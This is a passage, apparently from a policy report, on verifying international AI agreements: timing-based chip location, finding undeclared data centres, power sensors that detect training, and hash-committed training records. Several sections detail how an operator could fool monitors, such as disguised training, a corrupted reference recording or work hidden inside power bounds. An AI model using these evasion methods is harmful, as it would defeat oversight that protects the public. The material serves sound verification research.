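A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a request over the internet, the chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. Measurements from several servers in different places narrow down the area. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key and using it in a device near the server.

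Timing a chip's replies can locate it precisely enough to tell Singapore from Beijing, which is roughly what export controls require. It is much less useful for monitoring a state programme, because moving a chip 50 kilometres from a commercial data centre to an army base adds only half a millisecond to the round trip, and ordinary network delays could hide the difference. Chips on a closed military network would not reply at all. Scher and Thiergart regard the low precision as a possible advantage, since a government could show which region its chips were in without revealing the exact site. The check would probably be most useful for alerting inspectors to visit any site where chips stopped replying.

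The Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip exports introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to American Compass. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose remote location checks, but it could also accept on-site audits or another method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which would let a dishonest owner prepare for them. The objection is sound and applies equally to inspections under a treaty.

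Whether manufacturers could comply is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

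The bill was close to becoming law in early December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included it in the final version of the annual defence bill, along with a measure to block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package. A separate bill to reward people who report export violations had passed the Senate in May but not yet the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

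If it passes, the Chip Security Act will apply only to chips in foreign countries. American data centres, including the Pentagon's, would not have to prove where their chips are, and China would be unlikely to accept a treaty on those terms.

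## Finding data centres that a state has not declared

Chip tracking cannot account for every AI chip that companies have already sold, so a verifier must also look for data centres that might hold the missing ones. It cannot inspect every large building in China or the United States, so it would realistically start with evidence that outsiders can collect from a distance, use records and informants to shorten the list of suspicious buildings, and then inspect the few that remain.

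*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sources by how much consent they need from the inspected state. National technical means need none, inspections depend on it, and several other sources fall in between.

| Source | What it can show | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction, cooling and power equipment, heat | None |
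| Aerial images | The same, closer and from an angle | Permission to enter the airspace |
| Electricity records | Large, steady demand for power | The utility's cooperation |
| Permits and purchases | Planned equipment, owners, unusual orders | None if public, otherwise that of officials or suppliers |
| Intelligence work | Plans, messages, people involved | None |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a declaration | The state's |
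| Whistleblowers | Sites and plans invisible from outside | None for a tip, the state's for a protected channel |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a building contains AI chips | The state's, given in advance by treaty |

### What satellites show

Seen from above, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out from that how much power the chips use. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which is accurate enough to tell a 10-megawatt site from a 100-megawatt one.

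The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. Analysts used traces of moving fans in the pictures and, in one case, cars parked outside as part of their evidence that buildings had started operating. By August 2026 they put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. They did not need Huawei's permission, but Huawei was not hiding the site. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced that one of the buildings was complete.

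Finding an unknown site is much harder than following a known one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), by a trained imagery analyst, concludes that ordinary satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because even very large ones can look too generic to recognise. Satellite pictures also cannot show the chips inside. Epoch AI's searches often start with a tip. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched the county for cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana.

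For a government searching satellite images, deciding which of several million buildings to examine more closely is probably harder than paying for the images. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering all of China would cost about $140 million at the lowest price. The sharpest images cost many times more, and cloud can spoil them, but large states have their own satellites.

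Satellites are better at checking a claim about a particular place. In April 2025 the data centre company Khazna announced that the steel structures at its new site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. Satellite pictures suggest they were only nearing completion in August, though the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "complete". A verifier could compare a state's declarations with satellite pictures in the same way.

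Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because chips produce a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, probably fine enough to pick out individual buildings. But factories give off heat too, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists infrared tracking of data centres as a subject for future research.

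### How small a site outsiders can find

Data centres that nobody hides can be detected down to a size of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. This limit depends mainly on cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment starts to look like that of other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Visible cooling | Innocent sites with similar demand |
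|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, but only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

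The main evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is a test of an open-source satellite classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure depends on this single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than researchers working openly.

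The four missed sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. This matters because Scher and Thiergart are most worried about clusters of around 5,000 chips, which draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster. Twenty such clusters could do the work of one site with 100,000 chips, and if splitting the work cost 30% more, a government could easily afford it.

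Spreading chips across more sites also gives outsiders more chances to find one. If the verifier had a 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances were independent, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Finding one undeclared site would be enough to expose a violation, though not to stop it. The chances would not be fully independent, however, because the same ministry would probably protect all 20 sites in the same way.

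Megawatts are also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. On Epoch AI's figures, the Huawei site uses about 21 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, twice as much as a site with H100s, so outsiders should find it easier to spot. Newer chips make sites harder to spot because they need less power for the same computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold some 25,000 H100-equivalents of new chips in two years and about 100,000 in five. This trend would matter less if a verifier tracked new chips from the factory, because hidden sites would be left with old ones.

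All these limits assume that nobody is deliberately hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, but stress that the uncertainty is large. Even a site at the bottom of the range would be worrying under a strict cap, since 10,000 H100s could cross the draft treaty's training limit in about three days.

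### How much of the world's AI computing is already on the map

Epoch AI's public catalogue is the largest practical test of what outsiders can find. When it opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. That is around 15%, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. By 16 September 2026 the catalogue covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

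Owners are not necessarily hiding the other half, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and acknowledges that it misses many below 100 megawatts. Most of the searches began with company announcements, news reports or existing databases, so the tripling in a year does not show that outsiders could find a secret site. The catalogue is better evidence of how openly companies build. Most of its sites are also in the United States, although China is the country an American verifier would most want to map.

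Some sites are hard to assess even when nobody is being secretive. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

### Electricity, permits and purchases

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. An analyst with a utility's records could therefore list the customers with large, steady loads. The list would be long. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Most of the data centres would also be irrelevant, since more than 80% of the industry's electricity use in 2024 was not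 for AI.

Electricity records are more useful when they conflict with other evidence about a site. A building that looks like a small warehouse but draws 10 megawatts is worth inspecting, as was the Tarmiya site in Iraq, which had an oversized power supply. But the inspected state may own the utility or control its records, and a government hiding a site would try to keep the site's electricity use out of them.

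Building permits can contain detailed information about data centres. American data centres, for example, normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, their capacity, the address and the owner. Countries and even towns differ in what they publish, and few armed forces would post such documents online. Data centres also need many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that manufacturers' records could point to undeclared sites.

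Customs and banking records could provide other leads. A sudden rise in a region's chip imports, far beyond what its declared data centres need, would be suspicious. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. Wasil and colleagues describe a bank's report in the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in the seizure of more than $100 million. These methods are weaker against a state that makes its own chips and moves them between its own agencies, because fewer outsiders see the orders.

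### Intelligence work

Intelligence agencies can look for secret sites by recruiting informants, intercepting communications and breaking into computers. They don't need the state's consent to do this, and the largest states have decades of practice. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies because an international body with authority to spy would create new risks for every member. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

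Intercepting communications has limited value because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site, and a careful operator can remove most of what is visible from outside. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites.

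Countries with weaker intelligence agencies could rely on rivals to watch each other. If an agreement included the United States and China, a third country might trust each to look for the other's violations, because each would have an interest in finding them. Each would plausibly search, but might not report what it found, because its agency wanted to protect a source or its government was in trade talks. If it did report a violation, other countries would have difficulty checking evidence it would not show them. The inspectorate would need leads specific enough to investigate for itself.

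### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large AI project involves a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These figures leave out most of the people who build data centres, maintain the cooling and sell the equipment, any of whom might know about a secret site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that national authorities interview such people widely, and that international inspectors conduct fewer interviews, mainly to check the national reports.

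Interviews can expose a violation if people who have agreed to lie contradict each other. Whistleblowers can also expose one, and there is good evidence that rewards encourage people to report violations by companies. In the United States, whistleblowers can receive 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million, according to Wasil and colleagues.

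Those whistleblowers had their government on their side, but an engineer who reports a secret military data centre to foreign inspectors might face a treason charge. Baker and colleagues assume that the government may watch its employees and tamper with their computers, so they propose in-person meetings that the state agrees to in advance.

Under this proposal, the state would regularly send relevant employees to a building near their workplace that the verifier had secured. All of these employees would go, and all visits would be the same length, so neither attendance nor time spent inside would identify a whistleblower. Inside, employees could read the parts of the state's declaration that concerned their own work, on a supervised computer whose screen only they could see. They could then tell the verifier in private whether the declaration was true. The verifier would ask questions from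 an agreed list to protect unrelated secrets, and employees could tell their government if the verifier pressed them for more.

The state might leave people off the list or send impostors. The verifier could compare the list with published research and check that visitors knew what their jobs required. The impostors could also report the deception. Whistleblowers might receive asylum and money, with payment only for independently confirmed allegations, to discourage invented ones.

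Baker and colleagues write that a determined government could restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal, closely watched people who each knew little, and that it is unclear whether any incentive would overcome these precautions. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, and write that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. The cautious view seems better founded when the employer is a government, because most successful precedents involve companies.

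The plan also has a gap for undeclared sites. The visits work best for employees of a known project, but the staff of an undeclared data centre would not be on any list. The verifier would have to hear about the site from a supplier, a builder or a former colleague. Asylum also does not protect relatives who stay behind, and a tip detailed enough to be useful may reveal who gave it.

This evidence becomes weaker if AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people know what a project is doing. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still have to build, maintain and direct data centres. They also suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it could also become witnesses.

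### Combining weak evidence

No single source is reliable, so a search needs several. Suppose that satellite images, electricity records, purchase records and informants each have a 40% chance of revealing a hidden site. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail to reveal it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, which leaves about an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. The 40% is only an illustration, because nobody has published a measured detection rate for deliberately hidden data centres.

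The sources are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of all hidden sites are well protected, and each source has a 10% chance of revealing a well-protected site and a 70% chance of revealing a poorly protected one. Each source would find 40% of sites overall, but the four together would find only 67%, compared with 87% if they were independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the four would find 40%, the same as one source alone.

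This difference could decide whether a government cheats. In the earlier two-state example, deterring a government that hoped for lasting dominance required a detection rate of at least 78%, so a rate of 87% would deter it but 67% would not. Koopmanschap and Barten treat pictures and electricity data as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. That assumption is reasonable for a site nobody is hiding, but a government that is hiding one will probably try to disguise both its appearance and its power use.

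More sources also produce more false leads. Suppose each of the four sources wrongly flags 5% of 1,000 innocent sites that have roughly the right size and power demand. If one flag is enough to make a site suspicious, about 185 innocent sites will come under suspicion. Requiring two flags reduces that to about 14, but it also cuts the chance of catching the hidden site from 87% to 52%, even if the sources are independent. A sensible verifier would therefore treat one flag as a reason to order better pictures or ask the state about the site, and save inspections for sites that still looked suspicious afterwards.

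### Challenge inspections

Inspectors usually have to enter a suspect building to establish whether it is an AI data centre. Racks of AI chips are easy to recognise at close range, and a site that turns out to be something else, such as a paper mill, can be ruled out the same day. Baker and colleagues class inspections of suspect sites as a supplement, because inspectors first need to be told where to look and may never hear of a well-hidden site or a scattered group of small ones. But remote evidence needs inspections just as much, since a steady electrical load or a row of chillers cannot prove that a building contains AI chips.

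A treaty can secure states' consent to challenge inspections in advance, but a state can still refuse entry when inspectors arrive. The chemical weapons treaty shows that governments may never use the right to request an inspection if they first have to accuse another state in public. A yearly quota of visits that required no accusation might work better, and the size of the quota would matter as much as the quality of the satellites. If the list contained 14 innocent sites and one real one, inspectors choosing at random would have a 47% chance of reaching the real site with seven visits and a 20% chance with three.

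Scher and Thiergart point out that many large data centres have no AI chips but may run a government's classified networks. From outside, such a building could look the same as one housing a secret AI project, and even an owner that had never broken the agreement would have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out.

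## Measuring what declared chips are doing

The same chips can do both training and inference, so inspectors who have counted a data centre's chips still need a way to tell what the chips are doing. Four methods could help. Resident inspectors and cameras can watch the site, security features inside the chips can record their work, network taps can copy some of the data that passes between chips, and analogue sensors can measure physical signs of activity such as electric current.

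| Instrument | What it records | Who must trust whom | Fits existing chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | People, racks, cables, repairs | The state must trust the inspectors not to spy | Yes | Usable now |
| Security features inside chips | In principle, all code and data | The verifier must trust the chip and its makers | Partly, but insecure chips may need replacing | Basic versions on sale, treaty-grade versions years away |
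| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips or servers | Both sides must trust the device | Between servers, yes; between all chips, probably not | Needs research and development |
| Analogue sensors | Current, heat, electromagnetic emissions | Both sides must trust the sensor, but nobody has to trust the chip | Yes | Tests on single chips, and simulations |

### Inspectors and cameras

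Resident inspectors need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades six ways of verifying what operators do with AI hardware and rates only on-site inspection as ready now. Data centres already have security cameras, and Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident ones like the IAEA's. Inspectors could also check new buildings during construction for hidden rooms for undeclared chips. State officials would accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear inspections.

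An inspector can see whether chips are switched off and whether anybody has moved them. If a cap requires slow connections between small groups of chips, the inspector can also check the cables. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, whose outside connections could carry text to and from users but not the much heavier traffic of an ordinary large training run. Limiting connections this way would need only small changes to existing equipment. The limit may not work for long, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

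Inspectors cannot check most other rules on their own, so they may be most useful for protecting the other instruments, by checking seals and sensors and witnessing the recordings that some sensors depend on.

### Security features inside the chips

A chip could report its own work in more detail than any outside device could observe. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved software, and "confidential computing" runs a program in a protected area and signs the result with a secret key. Baker and colleagues describe how chips could combine the two to issue signed certificates identifying the code and data that produced a model. They think this approach could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

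However, the verifier would have to trust a chip that the inspected state owns and may have designed. In an agreement between the United States and China, American inspectors would often depend on Huawei's chips and Chinese inspectors on Nvidia's. Such features also have a poor security record. By Intel's count, researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

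Even counting a chip's operations reliably is difficult. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Network taps

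Large training runs divide the work among many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A tap would copy a random sample of this traffic, and the verifier would later compare it with the declared work, using methods that protect the contents. If taps could also send data in, the verifier might fill the chips' memory with random numbers and ask for them back, which would leave little room for an undeclared model.

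The inspected state would worry that a tap might leak secrets or sabotage its chips, and the verifier would worry that the state had altered the tap. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and keep them off the internet. The state would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key.

Taps between servers could be installed in existing data centres but would miss some of the traffic. Tapping every connection between chips would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that they sometimes package with the chip itself. Precise monitoring might require a tap or sensor for every chip, or millions of devices in total.

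Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a related device, a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated this approach as needing research and development.

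### Sensors outside the chips

A chip draws current whenever it computes, whatever its software reports. A verifier can clamp a sensor around a power cable in an existing data centre, and the readings do not pass through any hardware or software that the state controls. But the verifier has to infer what the chip is doing from these external readings. Baker and colleagues think such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing.

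A sensor can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and internal numbers of AI models. A government would have good reason to refuse such a sensor in a military data centre. Slower sensors should reveal less and may still be good enough to identify workloads, since Gargiulo and Kulp's method worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256.

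### Telling training from other work

Training looks different from inference. Both run data forward through the model, but in training the chips also work backwards to calculate how the model's internal numbers should change. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and non-AI work, using 17 AI models. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, sorted the recordings into these three groups with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from its examples.

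*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used chips' built-in sensors instead of a probe. It collected nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of Nvidia chip. Its classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. This method needs no extra equipment and reveals nothing about a model's contents, but it works only if the operator cannot forge the readings. Preventing forgery would require security features the chips do not yet have.

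Both methods were much worse at detecting some disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% against the most difficult disguise, though an additional rule raised it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises missing from their classifier's training data. When they added examples of a disguise to that data, the classifier caught it every time, but a real verifier might never obtain such examples. However, the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

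False alarms are also a problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misidentified about 3% of other work as training. If it monitored 10,000 chips doing other work, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them each time it ran.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A verifier could instead record the permitted work on the state's own chips and raise an alarm whenever a chip later does something different. Scher and Thiergart proposed this approach, which does not require examples of forbidden training or guesses about how a state might disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested it by recording 23.4 hours of current from one H200.

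Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (inference and idling). The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. To test continuous monitoring, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes among declared inference. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five successive windows did not look like permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

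These results are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The AI model had only 168 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the smallest model Gargiulo and Kulp used. The disguises did not adapt to the detector and did not include the one that had reduced detection most in the earlier studies. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detected, so the median delay covers only the other 141.

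An alarm from this monitor means the chip is doing something undeclared, though not necessarily training. When the H200 ran undeclared non-AI software, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

The method also depends on the reference, the recording of permitted work. An incomplete reference can cause obvious failures, as when Kimpson recorded only one type of inference and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

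The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. It learns what permitted work looks like from the first part of the reference, and the second part sets how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious. When idling appeared only in the second part, it scored as unusual but counted as permitted, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes but raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. An operator can cause the same failure by secretly training a model while the verifier records the reference. In one test, training that made up about 5% of the second part was enough.

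Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and make sure nobody trained a model during it. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using a short reference recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Afterwards they could occasionally run known training to check whether the monitor flagged it. This test training would have to resemble whatever training a state might hide, because a faulty monitor can catch ordinary training and still miss disguised training.

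Kimpson also tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One caught all three runs of one kind of hidden training, but mistook every window of a permitted task, reading users' prompts, for training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. The comparison is a little unfair because Kimpson used a smaller AI model and different recording settings, but a verifier who moved a classifier from a laboratory to a foreign data centre would face larger differences.

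### From one chip to 10,000

At one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a chip running all day would raise about 2.7 a day. A data centre has thousands of chips, and ten thousand of them would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, or about one every three seconds.

The true number could be very different, because the rate is based on a single alarm. The usual 95% range for one event in 8.8 hours would be roughly 700 to 150,000 alarms a day at a site of this size. The chip was idle when the alarm went off, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson's monitor was tested on declared inference for less than half an hour. It raised no alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of 6.3 an hour on each busy chip, or 63,000 an hour across the site. The test also used only one chip and one small model, so it does not show how the rate would vary between chips or with the much larger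 models that companies serve.

A verifier could pool the signals and respond only when many chips raised alarms at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds and chips raised them independently, about three of the 10,000 chips would be giving a false alarm at any moment. A hidden run would need about 320 H100s to pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within 90 days. If most of those chips raised alarms together, a threshold of 50 simultaneous alarms would catch the run, and false alarms alone would almost never reach it.

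However, false alarms will often be correlated. If a company began serving a new model that was missing from the reference, thousands of its chips might raise alarms at once. An operator that served many models would also have to declare and record every kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how much effort that would take.

The verifier could also follow each alarm with a second check, such as re-executing part of the declared work. If this check wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100, the 27,000 false alarms a day would fall to 270. That is still a lot for a team of inspectors, so computers would have to do most of the checking.

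### A meter for the whole building

Another way to pool the signals is to measure the whole data centre's power use with one meter. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, drawing a lot of power, then exchange results, drawing less, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because users' requests arrive at random.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or connections slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting signal. The method cuts the power record into 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in every frame, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next.

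In tests on simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator did not try to hide them. The meter only had to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A state would probably accept such a meter much more readily than a probe that takes millions of readings a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would still produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day. This produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run.

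They also tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one hid a large share of training from the new method. The most effective version of that disguise hid 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of readings still exposed 87% of the training runs. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection however long the readings continued. In a small experiment on real hardware, training an equally good model with this version of the disguise took 93% more compute. A state with plenty of chips might accept that, but it would need more chips or more time, which would give the verifier other chances to catch it.

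These figures are predictions, and nobody has yet compared the method with measurements from a real data centre, because companies keep such data private. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements but had to devise their own model of inference. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, also has a regular rhythm. Batteries that smooth a site's power demand to help the grid could hide the rhythm, so the verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

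The method also cannot distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. It would be most useful at a site that had declared only inference, or during a halt that still allowed people to use existing models. Under a cap, many sites would have permission to train, and the verifier would need to know how large each run was.

### How much computation a power meter can account for

Every operation uses energy, so a power reading gives an upper limit on how much computation can have taken place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how tight this limit is when the operator is trying to cheat.

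The energy used per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings, so the verifier must allow for the declared work having used a lot of energy. If it actually used less, the operator can use the difference for hidden work. Suppose that declared work uses half of a machine's capacity and that each operation could take between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. If every operation, declared or hidden, actually takes 1 unit, the operator can hide work that uses 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1, or 25%, of the machine's capacity. Uncertainty about the power used for cooling and idling increases the amount of work that can be hidden.

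Kimpson and colleagues measured the actual ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. The 116% is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 41%. When they assumed that the verifier could rerun the declared work and restrict how the chips ran, the upper bound fell to 5.9%.

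Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on the cap. If the same fractions applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, an operator who could hide 41% of the site's capacity would pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and one who could hide 5.9% would pass it in about 20 days. With 5.9% hidden, passing a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than 50 years. Power readings could therefore help to enforce a loose cap at a site of this size, but enforcing a strict one would require much more precise evidence.

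### Test facilities and pilots

Much of the experimental work has relied on one small facility, Amodo Design's Side Channel Cloud, which gives researchers access to AI chips fitted with sensors. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp each used a single H200 there. Their experiments show that the current from one chip can reveal most training under laboratory conditions, but not whether a sensor would work on a rack of chips, in a busy data centre, or against a government with years to prepare. Both studies published their recordings, so other researchers can use the same data to test new ways to detect or disguise training.

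The UK AI Security Institute has piloted on-chip security features with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using confidential computing for safety tests. But Anthropic wanted to cooperate, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of the technology.

Tests in working data centres would be the obvious next step. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls for Australia's government to support voluntary pilots that install instruments in data centres and give researchers access. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, where builders could include the instruments from the start. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but in October they did not yet have the hardware.

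## Checking a training run or model without copying it

Sensors can show that a chip is training something, but checking compliance with a cap or safety rule also requires knowing which model it is training, on what data and for how long. Inspectors could find out by reading the code and copying the model, but a government would have good reason to refuse, because anyone with a copy of the model file can use the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways a state could prove what it trained while keeping its model, data and code secret.

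Much of this work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a scheme for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. The paper assumes that a state will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. The verifier therefore needs only a high enough chance of detecting cheating and doesn't have to make it impossible.

### From sealed records to a repeat run

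The scheme relies on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. A state can therefore commit itself to a file by handing over the code, without showing the file to anyone.

Before training, the state would commit to its data, its settings and the initial values of the model's parameters (its internal numbers). During training, it would save regular snapshots of the model and hand over the hash of each one. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters at about 810 gigabytes. A hundred snapshots would fill about 81 terabytes, a modest amount of storage for a site that can train such a model.

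These records could still be false, because a state could hand over the hashes of a harmless run while its chips trained something else. Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software copy the piece of the model in its memory at random moments and store the copy's hash. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in a different model just before each copy. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check them for tampering, read the hashes and ask for the training records that explain them.

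Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. By the same formula, catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about ten times as many inspectors.

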